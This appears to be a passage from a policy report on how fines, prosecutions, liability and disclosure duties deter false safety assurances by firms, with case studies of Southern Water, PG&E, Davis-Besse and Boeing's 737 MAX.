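Fines are also a small part of what enforcement costs firms. In fiscal 2011, EPA enforcement led to $168 million in fines and required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012). A firm that hides a violation avoids the investment as well as the fine.

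### When firms measure their own pollution

Many American studies of water pollution rely on plants' own reports. If a fine leads a plant to falsify its reports, recorded violations fall and the fine appears to have worked. Independent measurements of emissions are better evidence, but few studies have them. Simpson and colleagues' averages do not separate false statements from other offences.

Raising the fine for pollution can make lying more attractive. Suppose a company is fined £1 million for failing a pollution test, and a faked test has a 10 percent chance of discovery. The penalty for faking must then exceed £10 million for faking to cost more than failing, on average. If the government triples the fine, the penalty for faking must rise above £30 million.

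### Southern Water's missing samples

In England, the Environment Agency polices water pollution and Ofwat regulates water companies' prices and finances. Since 2009 the companies have sampled their own treated sewage and reported the results, which Ofwat also uses when it sets prices. Sampling teams arrive without warning the staff who run the works. Under the original rules, if no water was flowing when a team arrived, it recorded "no flow". This did not count as a failure, and the company did not have to take another sample in that period.

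In November 2017, while gathering documents for an Ofwat investigation, Southern Water discovered that employees had deliberately prevented sampling. Its internal inquiry found that senior managers had taken part. Ofwat (2019) concluded that the company had deliberately misreported the performance of its treatment works.

The criminal case over the samples is still pending. In July 2026 the Environment Agency announced a charge of conspiracy to defraud against Matthew Wright, Southern Water's former chief executive, and three other former employees. The company faces separate permit charges (Environment Agency, *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*). The agency alleges that managers created "no flow" results when a works might fail, for example by having tankers take the wastewater away. It says the company itself assessed that this avoided about £45 million in penalties.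 Popplewell (2026), in *Matthew Wright v Medway Magistrates' Court*, rejected Wright's argument that the agency had no power to bring the charge, but did not decide whether the allegations were true. Southern Water said the charges related to "a historic set of failures", Reuters reported.

### The price of false data

Most of Ofwat's 2019 package of about £126 million was repayment rather than punishment. Southern Water had to return £91.2 million to customers, including compensation for the delay, because honest reports would have led to lower bills. The penalty was a further £37.7 million, of which the company paid £3 million as a fine and almost all the rest as additional rebates.

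A company that keeps £91.2 million if nobody notices, but returns it and pays another £37.7 million if caught, comes out ahead on average unless the chance of discovery is above 71 percent. The law capped Ofwat's penalty at 10 percent of the relevant turnover, about £56 million. Even with that penalty, the company would have come out ahead at any chance of discovery below 62 percent. These calculations leave out the possible cost of prosecution, and the £37.7 million also covered failures in running the works.

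Ofwat had already fined Southern Water £20.3 million in a case that included deliberate misreporting of customer service figures. In 2008 the regulator warned the company about manipulating and hiding information, according to Penningtons (2019), a law firm. The company has said that staff manipulated the sewage data from 2010 to 2017, so the earlier fine and warning deterred it for two years at most.

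### The £90 million fine

In July 2021 a criminal court fined Southern Water £90 million for discharging untreated sewage from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015. The sentencing judge counted 6,971 discharges, which lasted more than 61,000 hours in total (Johnson, 2021, *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited*).

At the Eastchurch sewage works on the Isle of Sheppey, pollution and false reporting went together. The works had to treat 219 litres of sewage a second before diverting any to storm tanks. A board across the inlet cut the flow to perhaps 100 to 130 litres a second, and the tanks overflowed 257 times in six years. The works consistently reported to the agency that there had been no spills. Staff knew about the problem, and a manager said the answer to his requests for repairs was "no".

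The judge reached £90 million in six steps:

1. He took the £1 million starting point for a deliberate offence causing the most serious harm and multiplied it by 2.5 because of the company's size.
2. He raised the resulting £2.5 million to £7 million for previous convictions, under-reporting, a focus on measures that brought in income, and obstruction of the investigation.
3. He took off £1 million for remorse and repairs.
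4. He applied the £6 million to each of 16 treatment works and added £3 million for another site, making £99 million.
5. He added £36 million, his estimate of what the company had gained.
6. He cut the total of £135 million by a third because the company had pleaded guilty.

The last step also reduced the part of the fine meant to remove the gain. The final fine was 2.5 times the estimated gain, so a company that anticipated a fine of this size could still have expected to profit if its chance of having to pay was below 40 percent. Under-reporting was one of four reasons for the increase in the second step, and the judge did not say how much of the increase was for under-reporting alone.

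Southern Water already had 168 convictions and cautions when it was fined £90 million. The judge found that earlier fines of up to a few million pounds had had no effect on its offending. Most fines in the industry are still of that size. The Environment Agency's *Southern Water fined £7.1 million for sewage pollution* reports over 70 prosecutions of water companies since 2015, with fines totalling more than £153 million. Without the £90 million fine, the average is about £900,000 per prosecution.

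### Southern Water's later record

The company released more sewage within weeks of the record £90 million fine, according to the Environment Agency's *Southern Water admits sea pollution*. In July 2026 it was fined £7.1 million for discharges at Margate and Broadstairs between 2019 and 2021, and in September it was fined another £2.4 million. Most of these offences came before the £90 million fine, so they are poor evidence of what it deterred, but they did overlap with the 2019 package.

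In the July case, the company had also broken an assurance, given to a court in 2016, that staff would be at Margate around the clock. It ended this cover in 2018, and nobody was on duty when equipment failed in July 2019. The company said investment had made the site more reliable and denied that it was saving money. Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water*, found no record of an adequate risk assessment and treated the failure as deliberate.

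The judge set one fine for each event and did not increase it when an event involved several offences, so three failures to report spills on time brought no separate penalty. Late reports had left the local council unable to warn swimmers. A company deciding whether to report a spill would learn little from this sentence about how much it could be fined for reporting late.

The judge saw "slight" objective support for Southern Water's claim that it had changed. The company had cooperated with investigators this time, brought back permanent staffing and begun many of the improvements it had promised. Ofwat (2026) confirmed that it had completed more than 1,000 actions at 293 treatment works under the 2019 agreement. But the Environment Agency's latest full assessment gave it two stars out of four (Jennings, 2026, *Southern Water keeps being fined for polluting Kent. Has anything actually changed?*).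 In November it had to pay £525,000 over sewage from a pipe that had burst 15 months earlier (Niño, 2026, *Southern Water must pay £525,000 after a burst pipe sent sewage running*). The improvement followed new management and closer supervision as well as the fine, so it is hard to credit the fine alone.

### What English law changed in 2025

During the investigation behind the £90 million fine, Southern Water's staff refused to hand over documents or answer questions, and courts convicted three of them of obstruction. The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025 lets courts imprison individuals in any case of obstructing the water regulators. Executives can also be prosecuted if they consented to the obstruction or their neglect led to it, according to the UK government's *Water (Special Measures) Act* policy statement. The government counted only five people prosecuted under the old obstruction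 offence since 1996, according to Full Fact's *Has the government introduced new criminal sanctions against water companies*.

The Act also makes smaller penalties easier to impose. According to Gordons' *Faster penalties as part of water system overhaul* (2026), the Environment Agency will be able to issue penalties of up to £500,000 on the civil standard of proof, which requires only that an offence was more likely than not committed.

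The first visible result of the new law was a ban on bonuses at six water companies, including bonuses for Southern Water's chief executive and finance director. The UK government publication *Government's new law sees unfair bonuses banned for six water companies* lists one pollution incident as the reason for the ban at Southern Water. But an incident's severity rating can depend on what the company reports. The Environment Agency put a 2020 spill at Margate in a lower category based on incomplete information, and later said it might have chosen a more serious one had it known the full facts. A bonus ban based on such ratings gives executives a new reason to play down a spill.

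Changes to the sampling rules deal with false data more directly, by making it more likely to be discovered. Under the 2019 package, the chance of discovery was too low for the penalty to deter companies. Companies must now reschedule a sample if there is no flow, and in 2026 the agency began taking its own samples to compare with theirs. The government has also promised to end self-monitoring.

### The Camp Fire

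In November 2018 a worn hook broke on an old PG&E transmission line in northern California and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The court fined it about $3.5 million, close to the most state law allowed. PG&E's annual gross profit was later about $17 billion, so the fine equaled close to two hours of that profit.

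The state utilities commission penalized PG&E $1.9 billion for the fires of 2017 and 2018, mostly by barring it from passing costs on to customers. The commission also set a $200 million fine but permanently suspended it because the company was in bankruptcy. Claims from fire victims, insurers and local governments were far larger. PG&E faced up to $30 billion in liabilities when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

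These events came after the San Bruno penalties, which had focused on the company's gas business. The Camp Fire prosecutor concluded that much the same failures had occurred in electricity transmission, where staff felt pressure to cut inspection costs.

### Liability without fault

California's constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes or damages their property for public use. If the government does not pay, the owner can sue for inverse condemnation. In 1999 a California court applied this rule to a privately owned electric utility. A homeowner whose house burns down has to prove only that the company's equipment caused the fire, and the company must pay for the damage even if it followed every safety rule.

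Experts on the state's wildfire rules, interviewed in 2023, thought this liability had influenced utilities much more than fines had. It can run to tens of billions of dollars, and the company owes it whether or not a regulator acts. Regulators often did not act. As of November 2021, the commission had issued no penalties for electrical safety violations found by its audits. When it penalised one utility for nearly 55,000 violations of its pole inspection rules, the penalty was $2.5 million, or about $45 per violation.

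San Diego Gas & Electric is the best example of liability working. Its equipment started a fire in 2007 that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes. After residents sued, the company improved its fire prevention well beyond what the rules required. The liability did not have the same effect on PG&E. In 2012 the commission asked PG&E to make a good-faith effort to work out whether it needed a fire prevention plan. It decided it did not, and sent a six-page summary of its precautions. In 2015 its equipment started a fire that killed two people, and in 2017 it started 17 of the 21 major fires in northern California.

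Several things probably weakened the deterrent effect of liability on PG&E. Until a company has caused a disaster, its managers may treat one as too remote to plan for, and PG&E could add to its profits every year by spending less on maintenance than its approved budget. It could also hope to pass the damages from any fire on to its customers. Courts had justified liability without fault partly because a utility can spread the cost among its customers, but the commission can refuse to allow this if the company was careless. The commission did not finally refuse San Diego Gas & Electric's request to recover $379 million from customers until late 2017, ten years after the fire that led to the request and too late to affect how PG&E had maintained its lines. Bankruptcy also limited what PG&E's shareholders could lose.

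Even when it works, this liability encourages utilities to prevent fires, not to report honestly on their equipment.

### The wildfire fund and the safety certificate

After PG&E's bankruptcy, California lawmakers feared that another wildfire could ruin a second utility. In 2019 they created the Wildfire Fund, a pool of about $21 billion for large fire claims, with shareholders and customers each providing about half. A utility can draw on the fund once its claims for a year exceed $1 billion or its required insurance coverage, whichever is greater. If the state utilities commission later finds that the utility acted unreasonably, it has to pay money back to the fund.

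How much a company repays depends partly on whether it has a safety certificate from the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), a state regulator. To get one, the company needs an approved wildfire plan, an assessment of its safety culture, safety reporting to its board and an acceptable executive pay system.

| | Utility with a certificate | Utility without one |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | It acted reasonably | It must show that it did |
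| If it acted unreasonably | It repays the fund up to a cap | It repays everything |
| If it consciously disregarded safety | It repays everything | It repays everything |

The certificate gives a regulator influence over a company before a fire, and experts said that losing it would quickly hurt the company's share price. The certificate also makes false assurances more valuable, because a company that exaggerates its progress may gain protection worth billions of dollars. The requirement to repay in full for conscious disregard partly offsets this incentive, but only if someone can prove what the company knew.

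Energy Safety has been reluctant to use this power. In 2020 it issued certificates despite finding "serious deficiencies" in every company's plan, arguing that refusal would delay improvements. By 2023 it had never denied one. The state auditor found in 2022 that whether a company carried out its plan did not affect whether it received the certificate. A utility could therefore gain protection for work it had promised but not done. Energy Safety did not report until February 2023 that PG&E had failed to substantially comply with its plan for 2020.

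The Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles in January 2025, less than a month after Energy Safety had issued a certificate to the local utility, Southern California Edison. In September 2025 the US government sued Edison, alleging that its equipment had started the fire. Edison had said that its equipment might have been involved, but the investigation was continuing. Officials warned that claims from the fire could exhaust the fund, and in September the state authorised another $18 billion for future fires, again split between shareholders and customers.

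### Pay tied to safety

California requires executive pay to depend partly on safety, which affects managers who may leave before their company pays any fine. Companies have some freedom in how they measure safety. After its bankruptcy, PG&E had to base a significant part of its long-term incentive pay on safety. Michael Wara of Stanford, an expert on the state's wildfire policy, suggested that such pay would have much more influence if executives had to wait ten years or more to receive it.

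Southern Water made a similar commitment in 2019, agreeing not to pay staff bonuses for personal targets on wastewater compliance if the company missed its overall commitments. But a bonus for good figures also rewards a manager who reports false ones, unless someone independent does the measuring.

### Who paid?

A common objection to fining utilities is that customers end up paying. That was only partly true in these cases.

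| Sanction | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Water, false data and poor operation, 2019 | £126 million | Shareholders, mostly through rebates to customers |
| Southern Water, sewage fine, 2026 | £7.1 million | Probably the investment budget |
| PG&E, manslaughter fine, 2020 | $3.5 million | Shareholders |
| PG&E, commission penalty, 2020 | $1.9 billion | Shareholders |
| PG&E, settlements of fire claims | $25.5 billion | Shareholders, and some victims who did not receive the full value of their claims |
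| Wildfire Fund | About $21 billion | Shareholders and customers, about half each |

Southern Water said in 2019 that the money for its £126m penalty would otherwise have gone on dividends, and that its planned investment would not fall (Brighton and Hove News, *Record £126m penalty for Southern Water*, 2019). By 2026 it had not paid dividends for years, and the judge accepted that any fine would probably come out of money for important investment. He did not reduce the fine for that reason, because it was less than 1 percent of the £1.16 billion the company had invested the year before. A much larger fine might have delayed repairs to the pumps that had failed.

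PG&E's shareholders bore part of the cost of its neglect, and so did people whose homes it had burned. Its shares lost most of their value between the fires of 2017 and its bankruptcy. PG&E paid half of a $13.5 billion settlement with individual victims in its own shares, and the trust handling their claims could not pay them in full.

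## Prosecution of firms and executives

Prosecution can lead to prison for the people behind a false safety assurance and a criminal record for their company. In two prominent American cases, at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio and at Boeing, prosecutors settled with each company and charged a few employees well below the top executives, but none of those charged went to prison.

### What prosecutors have to prove

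Three federal crimes cover most lies about safety to an American regulator.

| Offence | What the accused did | Knowledge requirement |
|---|---|---|
| False statement (18 U.S.C. § 1001) | Made a materially false statement to a federal agency, or concealed a material fact from it | Knew that it was false and meant to deceive |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (§ 371) | Agreed with someone else to obstruct an agency's work by dishonest means | Intended to defraud |
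| Obstruction of an agency proceeding (§ 1505) | Impeded a proceeding that was already under way | Acted "corruptly", meaning with an improper purpose |

PG&E was convicted of obstruction over its "draft" policy. The obstruction statute's definition of "corruptly" includes making misleading statements, so a half-truth like Patrick Thompson's could count as obstruction, but only after a proceeding has begun.

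All three offences require more than the NRC's rule in the VEPCO case, under which a company could be liable for a falsehood it believed. Courts treat deliberate ignorance, but not carelessness, as knowledge, so a manager who deliberately avoids checking can still be prosecuted. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010), the Department of Justice applied this to a manager who knew there was a high probability that his submissions were false.

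A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors need not show that any director knew. To convict an executive, though, they must prove what that executive knew, and they cannot rely on what a subordinate knew.

### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

Companies are easy to convict on this rule, so they have good reason to settle. A conviction can also cost a company government contracts, and a trial puts its internal messages in front of the public. Prosecutors save years of work and avoid the risk of losing. A typical deferred prosecution agreement goes like this:

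1. The company admits a written statement of facts.
2. Prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it.
3. For a fixed term, often three years, the company cooperates and reforms its compliance programme. It usually also pays a penalty.
4. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge. If it breaks them, they can go to trial and use its own admissions as evidence.

Prosecutors normally decide for themselves whether the company has broken the agreement. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge or drop the one they have filed.

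### Davis-Besse

The control rods at Davis-Besse passed through 69 nozzles in the reactor's steel lid. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes that steel if it leaks. In 2001 operators of similar reactors found cracks around some nozzles, which could eventually cause a nozzle to shoot out and coolant to drain from the reactor. The NRC wanted high-risk plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

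FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, FENOC, wanted to keep the Davis-Besse reactor running until it refuelled in spring 2002. Its staff estimated that shutting down in January would take the reactor offline for 45 days instead of 34 and increase the bill for replacement power. In autumn 2001, FENOC sent the NRC a series of letters arguing that its earlier inspections showed the delay was safe.

One letter stated that staff had inspected "the entire" lid in 1996. The engineer in charge of that inspection had estimated that he could see 50 or 60 percent of it. Another engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, first drafted a claim that staff had checked 95 percent of the nozzles in a 2000 inspection. He changed this to a "majority" after a colleague objected, and when asked what that meant, he said 90 percent. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) records that FENOC also based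 a risk calculation on the 1996 inspection, after the engineer who had carried it out assured the calculation's author that it was complete.

The NRC let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. In March workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant. An NRC official later said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

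In April 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, its largest ever, against FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which paid it. The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) attributes $5 million of the penalty to running the reactor with a leak. Only $110,000 was for failing to give complete and accurate information, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties.

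In a criminal settlement in January 2006, FENOC admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.35 million for community projects. It could not deduct the money from its taxes or recover it from customers. Prosecutors did not file a charge against the company, and the agreement expired after less than a year.

The penalty reflected the revenue that FENOC had gained by misleading the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). FENOC lost far more than that because the plant stayed shut until 2004, but the corroded lid would have needed replacing even if FENOC had been honest in its letters.

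### The employees at Davis-Besse

Four employees signed their own deferred prosecution agreements. Prosecutors indicted three others: Siemaszko, engineering manager David Geisen and contractor Rodney Cook. A jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three of five counts. Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Another jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts, and Gibbons (2010) upheld the convictions on appeal in *United States v. Siemaszko*.

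Geisen said he had relied in good faith on colleagues who had seen the lid. But before Siemaszko had finished reviewing the video recordings, Geisen told the NRC that staff had used them to verify the nozzles. He also wrote captions for photographs of the lid without, by his own account, watching the recordings or consulting the people who did the inspections. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this evidence was enough for a jury to find deliberate ignorance, and that other evidence could show actual knowledge (opinion reproduced in NRC, 2010).

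In a brief published by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, Geisen's lawyers warned that this approach threatened thousands of mid-level managers who deal with government officials. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Such managers can protect themselves fairly easily by checking their claims, as Geisen could have done by watching the tapes.

The NRC had separately banned Geisen from the nuclear industry for five years. A panel of its judges set the ban aside in 2009, and the Commission upheld that decision in August 2010, six weeks after the Sixth Circuit affirmed his conviction. The jury could convict him for deliberate ignorance, which may explain why the two cases ended differently. FENOC had agreed to pay for his lawyers unless it concluded that he had engaged in deliberate misconduct, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2011).

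Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio congressman, complained that prosecutors had indicted only "midlevel staffers" and called FirstEnergy's $28 million fine a slap on the wrist. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reported that the company's annual income was $878 million, so the fine was about 3 percent of it. Witnesses described pressure from senior managers to keep the reactor running, but wanting to keep it running is not in itself a crime.

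### What Boeing told the aviation regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. Boeing initially told the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that sets pilot training that MCAS would operate only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. Boeing then extended it to much lower speeds, including just after take-off.

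Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, learned of the change to MCAS in November 2016 and messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not correct what it had told the FAA's training officials, although other employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change. The training officials left MCAS out of their report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. The officials also decided that pilots of older 737s did not need simulator training to fly the new plane, which saved Boeing money and made the plane easier to sell.

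Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people in total. In both, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to force the nose down repeatedly, as described in McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026).

### The 2021 agreement and the breach

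In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement the same day. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the $2.51 billion Boeing agreed to pay. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The penalty equalled Boeing's gain from the offence, according to its 2024 plea agreement with the Department of Justice.

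Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the deception. They accused him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts were missing and that Boeing's factory had no record of workers removing the panel. In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing said it had honoured the terms.

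In its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the Department of Justice faulted Boeing for leaving the risk of new false assurances too high, though it did not accuse the company of another specific lie. A Boeing employee certifies to the FAA that each plane is airworthy, relying on factory records. Boeing's own reviews between 2021 and 2023 found that doing assembly work out of sequence could result in the delivery of an unairworthy plane. Senior executives still gave priority to moving planes through the factory, and the compliance staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in the reviews. An employee relying on the records could therefore certify an unairworthy plane, for the same reason that the word "tested" in a gas company's database could be wrong.

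### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept three years' probation and an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to a diversity requirement in the choice of monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's work. He later set a trial for June 2025, but in May the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing.

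| | 2021 agreement | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Families of crash victims | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Required spending on compliance, safety and quality | No set amount | $455 million |

The second payment brought the criminal penalty to twice Boeing's gain, the legal maximum. The fine would have been the same under the abandoned plea deal, but Boeing avoided a conviction and probation. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing also got to choose a compliance consultant in place of the independent monitor. The $455 million includes money Boeing had spent since July 2024, ten months before it signed.

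The agreement requires Boeing's chief executive to certify, at the end of its two-year term, that the company has met its compliance and disclosure obligations. It treats each certificate as a material statement to the government under the false-statement law, so an executive who knowingly signs a false one risks personal prosecution.

Some victims' families asked O'Connor not to dismiss the charge. He found their arguments compelling but dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, having found no bad faith by the government. Refusing might have achieved little, since the department had already promised not to prosecute, whatever he decided.

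The families appealed. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit had ruled that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was premature. In March 2026, it ruled that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, called this a bait-and-switch (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court also held that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, Fifth Circuit, 2026). It refused a rehearing on 22 May (*United States v. The Boeing Company*, Department of Justice).

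### Repeat offenders and individual charges

FirstEnergy, the parent company of Davis-Besse's operator, signed another deferred prosecution agreement in July 2021. Power Magazine reported that the company admitted conspiring to pay millions of dollars to the speaker of the Ohio House in exchange for a $1.3 billion bailout of two nuclear plants, including Davis-Besse. The first agreement, 15 years earlier, had not kept the wider company out of legal trouble, but this was a different crime and does not show that FENOC went back to lying about inspections.

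Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that 10 to 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. That figure does not establish whether settlements cause repeat offending, because very large companies have more opportunities to break the law and there is no comparable group of companies that prosecutors took to trial. Conviction does not always prevent further harm either. PG&E was on probation for its San Bruno crimes when its power line started the Camp Fire.

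Prosecutors usually charge no individuals when they settle with a company. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found individual prosecutions in about a third of them, mostly of middle managers. The Davis-Besse and Boeing cases were unusual because individuals were charged, though, as in most such prosecutions, they ranked below the senior executives. Trials of more senior people can also end in acquittal, as they did for Tokyo Electric's executives.

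### Was it right to settle?

The Justice Department defended the 2025 Boeing deal as "fair and just" and said it brought immediate accountability without a long trial, Airways reported. By the department's count, relatives of more than 110 crash victims supported the deal or at least wanted the case resolved before trial (One Mile at a Time, *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & “Felon” Label*). Under the two agreements, the families were promised a total of $944.5 million without having to prove anything in court.

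Settlements can also protect employees and customers who did nothing wrong, but this is a weaker reason to settle when the firm would survive a conviction. PG&E kept supplying gas and electricity after its conviction, because California could hardly do without it. Boeing was ready to plead guilty in 2024, so it presumably expected to survive a conviction too.

Neither case was resolved quickly. FENOC settled nearly four years after workers found the hole in the reactor lid. Boeing reached its first agreement less than two years after the second crash, but the case continued until 2026.

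Critics object that a company can treat a settlement as a cost of doing business. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Slams DOJ's "Sweetheart Deal" with Boeing* (2025) accused the government of letting Boeing "pay its way out of any accountability". The criminal penalties in the Davis-Besse case and the 2021 Boeing case support this objection, since each roughly matched the company's gain. A penalty of twice the gain would still let a company break even on average if it had a 50 percent chance of having to pay, before allowing for delay.

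Settling with Boeing in 2021 was defensible because it secured an admission and compensation when a trial was uncertain. The 2025 settlement is much harder to defend, because prosecutors could by then use Boeing's admissions against it and had concluded that the promised reforms were inadequate. The threat of trial gives the promises in a deferred prosecution agreement their force, but Boeing's breach led to a more lenient type of agreement, though one that cost the company more money. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business group, described a non-prosecution agreement as about "as good as it gets" for a company short of prosecutors dropping the matter.

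### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has made leniency more predictable. In May 2025 its Criminal Division promised not to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Previously such companies had only a presumption that they would not be prosecuted. A company that reports voluntarily but narrowly fails to meet the conditions can expect a non-prosecution agreement and a 75 percent cut in its fine. The division also restricted the use of outside monitors. In March 2026 the department adopted a similar policy for nearly all its corporate criminal cases.

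This is a more generous version of the discount for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell recommended. But Boeing's case weakens the incentive to self-report, because the company did not voluntarily report its deception, in the department's view broke its first agreement, and still avoided a conviction.

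## Duties to disclose to the public and to investors

A disclosure duty requires a firm to publish information about a hazard whether or not anyone asks. American water suppliers had fewer violations after they had to report them to customers, and workplaces improved after the safety regulator publicised violations at similar businesses nearby. In both cases, the regulator could check the published facts for itself. Investors can also sue over false safety claims, but courts often dismiss suits over vague claims, which gives firms a reason to avoid specifics.

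### How disclosure is supposed to work

In theory, a disclosure duty reduces a hazard in four steps:

1. The firm publishes information about the hazard.
2. Customers, workers, neighbours or investors understand it.
3. They respond, for example by complaining, demanding higher pay or selling their shares.
4. The firm expects this response and reduces the hazard to avoid it.

Any of these steps can fail. The firm may not have the information, or may falsify it. Readers may not understand a table of chemical concentrations. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group, found that American drinking water reports had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use. Customers who do understand a report may have no other supplier. They can buy bottled water, but Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) calculated in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United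 States?* that drinking probably accounts for only about 3 percent of household water use, so the supplier would hardly notice the lost sales. Managers who expect no response have no reason to change anything.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 10,000 households receive a report, 20 percent read it, half of those understand it, and a tenth of those complain. The company gets 100 complaints. If the company makes the report so obscure that only 5 percent of readers understand it, complaints fall to 10.

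### Water reports

Since the late 1990s, US law has required community water suppliers to report to their customers every year on contaminants and on any violations of drinking water standards. The method depends on how many people a supplier serves:

| People served | How the supplier must share the report |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | On request |
| 501 to 9,999 | In a public forum, such as a local newspaper |
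| 10,000 to 99,999 | By mail |
| 100,000 or more | By mail and online |

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They compared how violations changed at suppliers that had to mail their reports and at smaller ones that did not. For example, if violations fell from 10 a year to 5 at large suppliers and from 10 to 8 at small ones, they would attribute the extra drop of three to mailing. They estimated that mailing cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent.

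Baker and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 46,000 suppliers across the country, using data from 1990 to 2001. They matched suppliers on either side of each size threshold by their characteristics and their records before the law. Disclosure reduced violations of health standards by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted at least the four years they could observe. Whether suppliers had to disclose at all mattered more than how they did it. Mailing and online posting may have helped further, but the evidence for that was weaker.

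Public pressure may not explain the improvement, because some communities might be expected to complain more effectively than others, yet suppliers improved by similar amounts whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Baker and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that suppliers learned about their own problems by measuring and reporting them, but they had no data on suppliers' internal processes to test this. If they are right, a disclosure duty can work even if hardly anyone reads the reports. It would help most when a firm gives false assurances because nobody there has looked at the evidence, and least when the firm is lying deliberately.

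Some of the reported improvement may not be real. Earlier research found that suppliers sometimes chose their samples strategically to avoid recording a violation, and the national study could not check for this. Baker and colleagues tested whether suppliers had added more disinfectant, which kills microbes but can leave carcinogenic by-products, and found no sign that they had. The federal data are also incomplete. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations.

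### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States. It and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016, enough to reach less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces they covered. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters adopted a standard rule that regional offices would issue a press release when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices would send the release to local newspapers and the trade press.

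The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effects of publicity. Workplaces with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 are probably about equally dangerous, but only the one with the larger penalty was likely to appear in the news. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not try to stay just below it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same sector.

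After OSHA issued a press release, violations at similar workplaces within about three miles were 73 percent lower. Serious accidents also fell. By comparison, a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of Johnson's paper. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. In his 2017 draft, he had estimated 40 or more.

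A single press release can have a large effect because it reaches many employers at once. In slides from 2022, Johnson reported that similar workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved about 75 percent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. If there were 280 such workplaces, one release would have the same effect as 210 inspections.

The improvement occurred only where unions were strong. Johnson concluded that employers feared workers would use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Publicity may also have made managers think an inspection was more likely, but that would not explain why union strength mattered so much. Effects were also larger in areas with strong local newspapers. A press release could therefore have little effect where unions are weak and there is no local paper.

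In both the water and workplace studies, regulators could check the published facts. A laboratory can retest water, and OSHA's inspectors had already seen the violations that its press releases described. Neither study measured whether firms became more honest about evidence that only they held. A duty to publish violations would not have revealed TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, because holding such an estimate was not a violation.

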